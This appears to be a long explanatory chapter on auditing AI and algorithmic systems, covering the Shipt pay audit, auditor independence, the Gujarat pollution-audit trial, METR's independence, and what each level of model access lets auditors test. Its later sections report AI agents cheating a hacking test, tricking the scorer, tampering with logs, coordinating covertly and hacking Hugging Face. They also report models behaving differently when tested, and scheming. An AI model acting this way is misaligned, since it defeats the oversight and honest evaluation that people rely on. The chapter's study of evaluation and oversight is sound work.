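An auditor should first ask whether the tool works at all. Suppose the interview program gave every applicant a random score. On average it would select the same share of every group, so an audit that only compared groups would probably pass it. But the supermarket would be paying for random scores, and good applicants would lose jobs for no reason. Epic's first sepsis model missed most cases in the Michigan test, but if it had missed them equally often in every group, an audit of group differences alone would have found nothing wrong.

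### Letting affected people set the scope

The people a system affects often know which question matters, but Raji and colleagues note that they may lack the vocabulary or the evidence to raise it. Ways of involving them differ mainly in who has the final say. In a consultation, the company or auditor asks for their views and then decides what to do with them. On a paid panel, affected people are paid to help choose the questions and review the findings, although whoever picks the members still has a lot of influence. In an audit led by workers or a community, the people leading it choose the question themselves and may collect the data.

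Auditors can also build questions from problems that users report. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) notes that research on such user-driven audits has mostly consisted of small case studies. The recurring difficulties were combining the feedback, interpreting it and getting anyone to act on it.

### The Shipt workers' audit

Shipt is an American grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target. It used to pay its workers $5 an order plus 7.5 per cent of the value of the goods, so a $50 order paid $8.75 before tips. In spring 2020 it began testing a new formula that it did not publish. Shipt said the formula would reflect the effort each order took, but many workers said they were earning less.

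Worker-organisers and the non-profit Coworker.org started to investigate by asking workers for screenshots of their pay history, which they typed into a spreadsheet by hand. That summer, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) joined them. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe what they did next:

1. The organisers talked to workers one to one and brought their concerns to video meetings with the researchers. Together they agreed on five questions: how Shipt was introducing the formula, whether it changed pay, how many workers it affected, whether some fared worse than others, and what workers earned per hour.
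2. The researchers built a text-message service that read the screenshots automatically. The organisers preferred this to a website because many of the workers had no desktop computer. In return, workers could get figures on their own pay and tips.
3. The organisers recruited workers through online forums and word of mouth. By October 2020 the service had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. After removing likely reading errors and anyone with fewer than ten orders, the researchers had 5,271 orders from 140 workers.
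4. Because the old formula was public, they could calculate what it would have paid for every order. If the actual pay was different, they took the order to be under the new formula. One order worth $187.55, for example, paid $14.00, when the old formula would have paid $19.07.

The new formula paid workers $0.57 more per order on average, but about 41 per cent earned less than they would have under the old one. Half of those workers lost at least 10 per cent, and the same people tended to lose week after week. The researchers also estimated that base pay, without tips, fell below the state minimum wage in 35 per cent of shifts. The estimate is rough because they counted all the time between a worker's first and last delivery of the day, including any breaks.

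Shipt replied that "average base pay levels remain consistent overall", according to MIT Media Lab's *Shipt's effort-based model is cutting pay for 40% of workers*. The audit didn't contradict this. If the question had been whether average pay had fallen, the answer would have favored Shipt. The audit revealed the pay cuts because the workers had asked who was earning less.

The 41 per cent figure may not hold for Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000. The 140 workers volunteered during a pay campaign, and people who suspected a cut had more reason to take part. The comparison for each worker is much stronger, because it compares actual pay with what a known formula would have given for the same orders. But it doesn't show whether the new formula was fairer. The screenshots didn't give the distance driven or the time spent shopping, so the researchers couldn't check whether the workers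 who lost money had been doing easier orders.

### Token consultation and unpaid work

The Shipt organisers could change the questions, reword the text messages, and export the pooled data for their own campaign. Many consultations give participants much less control. Raji and colleagues observe that in an impact assessment, the company's own staff normally organise the consultation and interpret what people tell them. A vendor could meet with disabled applicants after it has fixed the scope, ignore what they ask for, and still list the meeting in its report. A reader could check for this by looking for a question that participants added, or an objection that the company published with its answer.

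Real participation takes work that is often unpaid. The Shipt organisers spent many hours copying out orders before the researchers arrived, and afterwards they recruited participants. Workers who contributed received information about their own pay, but the researchers did not test whether they found it useful. Calacci and Pentland argue that workers shouldn't have to go to such lengths to understand their pay.

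Paying participants would compensate them for their labour but wouldn't give them control of the data. The pay records could reveal someone's whole income if Shipt was their only job, and Calacci and Pentland acknowledge that the workers didn't own the data set. Calacci and Pentland had also hoped that workers would be able to run such audits themselves. At the time of publication, no worker group had yet used the tool without researchers, partly because running it and analysing the results still required technical skills.

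## How being chosen and paid by the audited company changes an audit

A company that commissions an audit usually picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same auditor again. It may also buy other services from the auditor's firm, such as advice on fixing what the audit finds. This gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy, even if nobody at the company asks for a favourable report.

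Some auditors will soften their findings to keep a client. Audits can also become more lenient without any auditor changing behaviour, because companies can look for auditors who are already lenient, and strict ones then lose business. Auditors may also be biased without noticing it. Bazerman and other psychologists have argued that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

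### A worked example

Suppose a consulting firm audits the program that scores job interviews and finds a serious fault. It can report the fault plainly or play it down. The figures below are invented.

- The firm makes a profit of $50,000 on each yearly audit. The vendor is about to decide whether to renew for three more years, which would be worth $150,000.
- If the vendor renews, it will also buy a consulting project next year, worth another $100,000 in profit.
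- The chance of renewal is 90 per cent after a lenient report and 40 per cent after a strict one.
- There is a 5 per cent chance that someone discovers the leniency. The firm would then lose $1 million in fines and lost clients.

expected gain from leniency = (0.9 − 0.4) × ($150,000 + $100,000) = $125,000

expected cost of leniency = 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

So the firm does better by $75,000 if it plays down the fault. Each remedy changes a different part of the sum:

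| Remedy | What changes | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $125,000 | $50,000 |
| A central fund pays, but the vendor still picks the auditor | Nothing in the sum | $125,000 | $50,000 |
| Ban on other services | Consulting profit falls to zero | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Rotation after one more year | Future audit profit falls to $50,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Ban and rotation together | Both of these | $25,000 | $50,000 |
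| Random re-checks | Chance of discovery rises to 20 per cent | $125,000 | $200,000 |
| A regulator assigns auditors and bans other services | The report no longer affects future work | $0 | $50,000 |

In this example, a central fund makes no difference on its own because the vendor still chooses who receives the money. A fund would stop the vendor from withholding a fee or adding a bonus, but the example doesn't include either. The example also probably overstates the benefit of rotation. An audit firm known for leniency can attract other clients, so losing one after a year may not matter much.

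### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on these remedies comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who measures pollution on three visits and sends the report to the plant and the state regulator.

The scheme already had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, renewed every two years, which they could lose for filing an inaccurate report. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But the prices suggested that many auditors weren't auditing properly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the area, cost roughly 40,000.

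Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
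- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned to measure a random 20 per cent of the readings again, without warning. These colleges never audited such plants themselves.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

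The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

Auditors under the old system often filed false reports. For airborne particles, they reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were over it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

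Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to what would be roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some auditors still cheated. Auditors reported airborne particle levels just under the limit at 39 per cent of plants, while the colleges' readings showed this at 14 per cent.

The improvement probably didn't come just from more honest firms joining the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, with firms reporting more pollution at plants that hadn't hired them.

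About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

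The trial tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Raji and colleagues cite it as evidence that audits are more accurate when a common pool pays for them, but the trial only supports a conclusion about the four parts combined. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but also explain why the parts probably depend on each other. If nobody re-checks the readings, a plant can undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe. Re-checks are a weak deterrent if lenient auditors keep getting hired. And if the fee is too low to cover the cost of the measurements, an assigned auditor may not take them.

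The trial also shows that certification and a limit on tenure were not enough to prevent false readings while the plants chose the auditor. Both rules were in force under the old system, when auditors were falsifying more than a quarter of the readings.

### Evidence from other kinds of inspection

The incentive to renew is especially clear in vehicle emissions testing. In research that Raji and colleagues review, car owners were much less likely to return to a testing station that had failed their car, the same pattern as the 90 and 40 per cent renewal rates in the example. Owners who could choose their inspector also chose more lenient ones. Private stations with more opportunities to sell the customer other services were more likely to pass cars that didn't meet the standard.

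Credit ratings offer another comparison, because some agencies are paid by the companies they rate and others by investors. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies that had ratings from one agency of each kind. The two ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Most of the evidence suggests that auditors and consultants also do less reliable work when they can sell the client other services. Causholli and colleagues (2014) found that financial auditors did worse audits for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later. Murphy and Sandino (2009) found that pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives if they also sold the company other services. The best-known case is Enron, the American energy company, which paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting while overstating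 its profits by $1.5 billion. But Raji and colleagues also report a study in which the chance to sell other services had no effect on the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets, so the harm may depend on the type of report.

Familiarity also seems to make auditors more lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were easier on businesses they had inspected before. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since a factory may have improved after the earlier visit. Another study found that credit rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with the client.

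Rotating auditors is the obvious remedy for familiarity, but the evidence for it is mixed. One study of financial audits found few benefits from changing the lead partner, but companies did correct their published accounts more often in the first two years after a change. This suggests that a new partner notices things the old one missed or let pass. Rotation also loses the knowledge of a client's business that auditors build up over time. Research on food safety inspections describes the same trade-off. Inspectors who visit a site often may understand it better, but social pressure and bribery also become more likely.

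### How much of this applies to AI

The incentives are the same in AI, so the effect probably runs in the same direction. Its size may differ, and Duflo and colleagues warn against assuming that their results hold in other sectors.

The biggest difference between Gujarat's pollution audits and AI audits is in how an auditor can be lenient. In Gujarat, the regulations fixed which pollutants to measure and what the report should contain, so a lenient auditor had to write down false numbers. An AI auditor can usually be lenient while reporting results truthfully, by agreeing to test an old version, leave out a group of applicants or examine one product out of ten. A second team that repeated the same tests would get the same results and find nothing wrong. Re-checks of AI audits would therefore have to cover what the auditor chose to test as well as the measurements.

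When an AI audit produces numbers, re-checking them may be easier than it was in Gujarat. Pollution changes from day to day, but a vendor can store the exact version of a program that an auditor tested. A regulator could give that version to a second team and have it repeat a random fifth of the tests. This wouldn't work as well for judgements, such as whether a frontier company's staff would notice if an AI agent misbehaved, because two competent evaluators could disagree without either being lenient.

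Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors who can do each other's work, such as the dozens of certified firms in Gujarat. Many firms could probably learn to check hiring software, but few organisations can assess the risks of a frontier model from inside the company. This scarcity may protect evaluators a little, since a company that drops a strict one can't easily find a lenient one with the same reputation.

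The fall in pollution is the Gujarat result least likely to carry over to AI without similar enforcement. Accurate audits reduced pollution there partly because the regulator could act on them. An AI company that faces no penalty for bad audit results has much less reason to change.

### HireVue and pymetrics

In the two best-known commissioned audits of hiring software, the audited company influenced what the audit covered. There is no evidence in either case that the auditors reported a false result.

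According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the scope of ORCAA's audit and publicized the results through its own public relations channels. ORCAA reviewed the documents for one assessment but did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. That might have been reasonable if HireVue had described the audit in those terms. A narrow audit can still help the company that ordered it, for example by showing that its plans ignore some group of applicants. The problem was HireVue's public account of the work, which nobody could check against the report without signing a non-disclosure agreement.

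The university researchers who examined pymetrics called their method a "cooperative audit", and the company helped frame their questions. There is a good argument for working this way, since the company's staff could explain what the code was supposed to achieve and peer-reviewed publication let others criticise the method.

A company can give auditors access without helping to choose their questions. Pymetrics could have opened its code to researchers who had already agreed on their questions with job applicants or a regulator. Raji and colleagues think the company's part in framing the questions compromised the audit's independence. Peer review only partly solves this, because reviewers can judge whether the researchers answered their questions properly but may not know which questions the company would have resisted.

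### Dependence without payment

An evaluator can also depend on a company without taking its money. If the evaluator needs unreleased models and internal files, the company can end the work by withdrawing access. In the worked example, future access would replace future fees, and the rest of the calculation would stay the same.

METR is the most prominent example of an evaluator that says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Beth Barnes of METR has written that this includes payment for running evaluations. METR also says it can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It runs on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so an AI company couldn't bankrupt it by cutting ties.

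METR does accept free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell use of their models. It describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing evaluators such as METR inside frontier companies and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejected the comparison. The essay is hostile in tone, and its arguments vary in strength.

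The strongest concern is that the audited company has power over its auditor. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can stop cooperating with METR at any time, and METR's staff know this. METR's funding policy doesn't change this. Henry Papadatos, director of the AI safety group SaferAI, similarly told Curi (2026) in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that what the companies were doing was good but "only based on their goodwill".

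Gyges also objects to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants generally couldn't audit people they had lived with or dated, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which seems sensible. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

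The argument about money is more mixed. Gyges is right that free tokens have a cash value, and that an organisation that accepts them isn't fully independent even if it refuses cash. Gyges then traces donations back to Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR but admits having no proof.

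Even if that suspicion is wrong, donor funding can link an evaluator's income to the success of the companies it assesses. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. If a donor's wealth is in AI shares, a damaging report could reduce the money available for later ones. This incentive is much weaker than a client's threat not to renew, since nobody has to reward a favourable report.

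Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to monitor Anthropic. This may well be true, but it is a problem of capacity rather than independence, since a government inspectorate of 35 people would have it too.

METR has not always claimed the role that Gyges says it can't fill. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that people should not consider METR to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that METR hadn't intended to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. It described METR's early work on those models as informal pilots. Defenders of the present arrangement told Curi that the AI research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models, which explains the ties between evaluators and those companies but doesn't remove them.

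METR's published work gives some idea of how it behaves under this pressure. In 2026 it reported new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. An evaluator that only wanted to please the companies might have withheld them. But companies benefit from learning about weaknesses they can repair, so these reports are only weak evidence of what METR would do with a finding that Anthropic wanted to keep private.

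Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that, during its review, they changed minor wording and some of their methodology but none of their conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but they knew about the veto before they started writing, and readers can't tell whether it affected their first draft. In its later assessment of Anthropic's research, METR published its main conclusions but had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative.

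Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's funding policy does much to secure financial independence. Operational independence is harder for any evaluator to achieve while the company controls the access the evaluator needs to do the work.

### Comparing the remedies

The best-supported approach is to assign auditors, pay them from a pooled fund and have someone re-check their work. This combination would suit hiring software, where an agency could collect a fee from every vendor and choose auditors from a certified list. Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or a central fund pay. Doing only one of these would be risky, judging by the evidence from Gujarat. Lawmakers have been reluctant to take the choice away from companies, and the EU's proposed Digital Services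 Act counted auditors as independent even if the audited company had picked and paid them.

A regulator would have few evaluators to assign to frontier models, and one chosen at random might lack the necessary expertise. A more modest version would let the company object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a security risk, but not choose the replacement. The regulator would also need the power to keep the evaluator in place, because assignment alone would solve the problem of fees but not METR's problem of access.

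Banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit is cheaper and needs no new fund. Such bans matter most for large consulting firms. Anthropic has engaged Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR, and a firm like Accenture could gain much more from a company's other business than from the evaluation. A ban should probably cover work the firm hopes to win as well as work it already has, because the financial auditors in Causholli's study did worse audits when clients were merely willing to buy other services later.

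Cooling-off periods restrict moves between AI companies and evaluators. A rule could stop former Anthropic employees from assessing Anthropic for two years. It could also stop evaluators from taking a job at a company they have just assessed, which might matter more, since the prospect of a salary can influence an evaluator much as the prospect of a fee does. The studies of rotation and familiarity offer only indirect support for such rules, and the rules could make hiring much harder in a small field. Barnes says that METR has to compete with frontier companies for staff, and a ban on moving to them would make its jobs less attractive.

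Disclosing conflicts of interest is the least demanding remedy and is worth doing in any case. It lets readers be more sceptical, but they can't tell from a list of friendships and free tokens whether a report is biased, or by how much. Knowing about a conflict also does little to end it. Before the trial in Gujarat began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, but the plants kept buying them.

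## What each kind of access lets an auditor test

An auditor who needs a company's cooperation can only test what the company makes available. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which has since campaigned for deeper access for evaluators like itself.

| Access | What the auditor receives | In the case of the interview program |
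|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the auditor chooses | Submit recorded interviews and read the scores |
| Grey-box | Some internal information too, such as how likely the model thought each possible output | See how close an applicant came to a different score |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any test on the model's internals, but not to copy the model | Trace a score through the model on the vendor's computers |
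| White-box | The whole model | Take a copy away, examine it and retrain it |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how the company built and uses the system | Read the training data, past test results and complaints |

In the first four rows, each level includes everything in the row above. Outside-the-box access is separate, since an auditor could read every document a company holds without being able to run its model.

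### Black-box access

Black-box access lets an auditor test what a system does with a particular input. If a reporter submits the same answers in two accents and gets two different scores, the program has a fault, whatever the cause. *Gender Shades* measured error rates this way, without seeing any vendor's code.

In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google was probably right about some questions, because code is a poor guide to whether an accent lowers a score. But there are several things that inputs and outputs can't settle:

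- Which part of the system produced the result. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. This matters if someone steals the model, because the thief won't have to use the filter.
- Why the system did it. An auditor can ask a chatbot for its reasons, but Casper and colleagues report that the reasons language models give tend not to match how they reached the answer.
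- Whether a repair worked. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer those correctly and leave the underlying fault in place.

Some tests also need inputs that are hard to get. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator says that responsibly testing how well models exploit serious, unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

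### How many queries an auditor needs

Rare failures are expensive to find by querying. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each query, and the queries are independent. The chance that *n* queries all miss the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to fall to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works for small *p* because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

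If a system fails on average once in 10,000 queries, an auditor who sends 1,000 queries has a less than 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure. The chance rises to 63 per cent with 10,000 queries and about 95 per cent with 30,000. Yet if people use the system a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

By the same formula, an auditor who sees no failures in 30,000 queries can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. That may be low enough if a failure means a wrong film recommendation, but not if it could kill someone.

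In practice, the auditor often needs more queries than this. If whoever marks the answers misses half of the failures, the auditor needs 60,000. Estimating the failure rate to within about 20 per cent takes roughly 100 observed failures, or a million queries. Testing on this scale may be practical for a chatbot, where software can send the questions and mark the answers. For the interview program, making even 30,000 ten-minute recordings would take 5,000 hours.

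Auditors can save money by editing existing recordings, but then the queries are no longer independent. If an auditor makes 100 versions of each of 300 interviews, and a failure depends on something about the speaker's voice, the audit has only tested 300 voices.

### When test inputs differ from real use

The *p* in the formula is the failure rate on the auditor's queries, which may not be the rate in real use. Suppose 1 per cent of applicants have a stammer, and the program fails on 1 per cent of them and on nobody else. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the auditor's recordings include no one with a stammer, the failure rate in the test is zero, and the auditor could submit 30 million recordings without finding the fault.

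An auditor who suspected a problem with stammering would need only about 300 recordings of people who stammer. So knowing where to look, from a complaint or an old internal test result, can cut the work a hundredfold.

A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations have to allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. A company can cause the same problem by giving auditors a more carefully checked version than its customers get. In both cases, more queries of the same kind won't help.

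Unannounced tests are one safeguard, and they work well against a company that prepares for audits. The auditor opens an ordinary customer account, sends requests that resemble real ones, and doesn't tell the company which requests are tests. The engineering colleges in Gujarat re-measured pollution without warning for much the same reason. The tests work less well if the requests look artificial.

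Auditors can also compare test results with records of real use. Suppose a chatbot fails on 3 of 30,000 test questions, but on 30 of 30,000 real requests that the auditor picked at random from the company's logs. The difference is too large to be chance. Real requests may be harder, or the chatbot may behave differently under test. To find out which, the auditor can resubmit the logged requests under test conditions. If about 30 still fail, the requests were harder. If only about 3 fail, the test conditions probably changed the behaviour.

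This comparison needs the company's logs, so black-box access isn't enough. The auditor should draw the sample, since the company could otherwise choose the logs that make it look best. Someone has to remove personal details first. Developers already use evidence from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

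### White-box access

An auditor with white-box access gets the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The auditor can also see the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input, and its gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output.

Gradients make it much easier to search for failures. A white-box auditor can use them to calculate which small change to an input would push the output towards a failure, make that change, and repeat, while a black-box auditor mostly has to guess which inputs might cause trouble. Casper and colleagues conclude that gradient-based searches are more efficient and find unusual failures more reliably, and that a model that withstands them is probably more robust. But a search may turn up an input that no real user would send. That input shows that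 a failure is possible, but the auditor still needs realistic queries to estimate how often it happens.

An auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to check for abilities that its safety training has hidden. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a black-box test may therefore still be able to fulfil such requests. This matters most if the company plans to publish the model's weights or if they might be stolen.

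Later work on frontier models mostly supports the case for deeper access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model, the reasoning it writes before answering. Ordinary black-box access doesn't allow such edits. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and in another comparison it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such reasoning. Edited text could disturb a model for other reasons, but that is less likely to be the whole explanation because removing and inserting the reasoning had opposite effects.

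Reading the chain of thought isn't always enough either. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unstated awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness the model put into words. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* adds that competition may push developers towards models that don't reason in readable text, which would leave auditors more dependent on access to model internals.

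Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a company's own testers used any other kind of access, outsiders should get the equivalent unless the company can show they don't need it. This seems a reasonable default, because the company has already decided that its own staff needed the access to test properly.

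White-box access has limits that more access to the same model won't fix. The weights don't record where the training data came from, what a customer uses the scores for, or whether anyone reads the complaints. It can also be hard to know what to look for. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Even an auditor with the whole model could be unable to answer that question with much confidence.

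### Outside-the-box access

Outside-the-box access ranges from a short public summary of a model to its source code, training data, internal test results and conversations with staff. It lets auditors trace a fault to the decision that caused it. If the interview program marks down speakers with foreign accents, the vendor may have trained it on too few of them, or trained it to copy managers who had marked them down in the past. The auditor can check which happened, which matters because adding more recordings of these speakers would fix only the first problem.

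Information about how a model was developed can also change how an auditor interprets its test scores. A model may do well because its training data included the test questions, and the surest way to find out is to search the data. In the sepsis dispute, the Michigan researchers could explain the gap between their figures and Epic's because they knew Epic's definitions.

An auditor who sees only a company's documents can check whether its argument holds together, but not what the system does. If the company reports that a test found nothing, the auditor has to take its word for it. Jurkovic and colleagues stated this limit at the top of their October review, which they based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and described as relatively lightweight. Casper and colleagues want every audit to disclose its access and methods, since a finding of no problems means little without that information.

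### Training records and intermediate versions

Some evidence exists only while a developer is building a model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine three kinds of this evidence. The main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

The least intrusive method is to test checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. An auditor who tests only the final version could miss a worrying tendency that appeared halfway through, either because later training removed it or because the model no longer shows it openly. Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect at intermediate stages, but thinks it likely. Nobody has yet caught a model scheming in this sustained way outside experiments, so nobody has been able to check the method on a real case.

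Training data can show whether the developer rewarded the behaviour. A checkpoint test may find that a model games its instructions in an artificial exercise, but it would be much more serious if the model had done so repeatedly in real training and been rewarded for it. The data may also reveal what caused the behaviour. A developer can replace one faulty data set fairly easily, but a slight incentive spread over hundreds of training tasks is harder to remove. Apollo worries that a company's own staff will be under pressure to conclude that the problem was easy to fix.

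The third kind of evidence is a log of the developer's decisions. Suppose engineers see alarming reasoning in a model and train it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it 20 times may teach the model to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. The final model could look the same after one intervention or 20, so an auditor could learn the number only from the log. Apollo admits that nobody knows how many interventions are too many, so for now an auditor could report the number but would struggle to pass or fail a company on it.

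Outsiders can do much of this work during training, so it doesn't have to delay a release. An audit of the final version usually does delay the release, which gives the company a reason to keep that audit short.

### The Hugging Face incident

Over several days in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each in a supposedly separate computing environment, used a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

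OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. This strongly supports Apollo Research's September argument that testing the final version could not have caught the incident, because outside evaluators who wait for a release would never have received this model. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, had told Axios in July that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

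Apollo argues more broadly against relying on final tests. Long before its public release, a model used inside the company could run unauthorised copies of itself there or interfere with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on company procedures that a test of the model alone wouldn't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every agent and what staff do after an alert.

OpenAI's staff had at least as much access as any outsider would have had, and the company's safeguards still failed, so the incident doesn't show that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack. To do better, outsiders would have had to check beforehand whether the agents' environments were really separate and whether the monitors would notice a shared message board. They would have needed to examine the company's set-up to do this, but not the model weights.

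*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside investigation done after the incident, with six days' work at OpenAI's premises covering events from 26 June to 13 July. An auditor who arrives after an incident knows which records to ask for but depends on the company having kept them. In this case, the agents had tried to alter some logs.

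Outsiders can also examine how companies use AI internally. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR received raw chains of thought from the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to repeat on a schedule, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

### What METR and Apollo get to see at OpenAI

In October 2026, METR published a set of proposals, including one on how to tell the public more about the risk that people lose control of frontier AI. The following month, OpenAI announced its plans for an alignment assessment by METR, which would look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good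 Evaluators*. METR would have access to:

- relevant checkpoints, which it can query itself
- rollouts, the full records of what the model did, from both training and evaluations
- the records of OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour during the run

This would let METR look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and try to reproduce them on a checkpoint. METR would set its own priorities within the training run. But finding no such failures would provide little evidence about OpenAI's other training runs, because this first phase covers only one.

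Apollo's list covers more about how OpenAI trained its models. It includes training data, conversations with researchers and records of OpenAI's interventions, none of which are on METR's list. METR may see more than its list suggests, because OpenAI says that assessors in general may get source code, documentation and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months on four questions, each of which needs different evidence. Training data can help show whether training encouraged a model to subvert its developers' controls. Tests on checkpoints can show whether evaluators can provoke such behavior. Apollo needs logs to find out whether it has happened in internal use, and has to test the monitoring to learn whether anyone would notice.

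### The released system and its use

The released version is still worth testing because only it has the final combination of model, filters, tools and instructions. A model that passed every test in the laboratory might become dangerous once the company connects it to a web browser. Similarly, a safe score from the interview program could become unfair if the supermarket sets the wrong pass mark.

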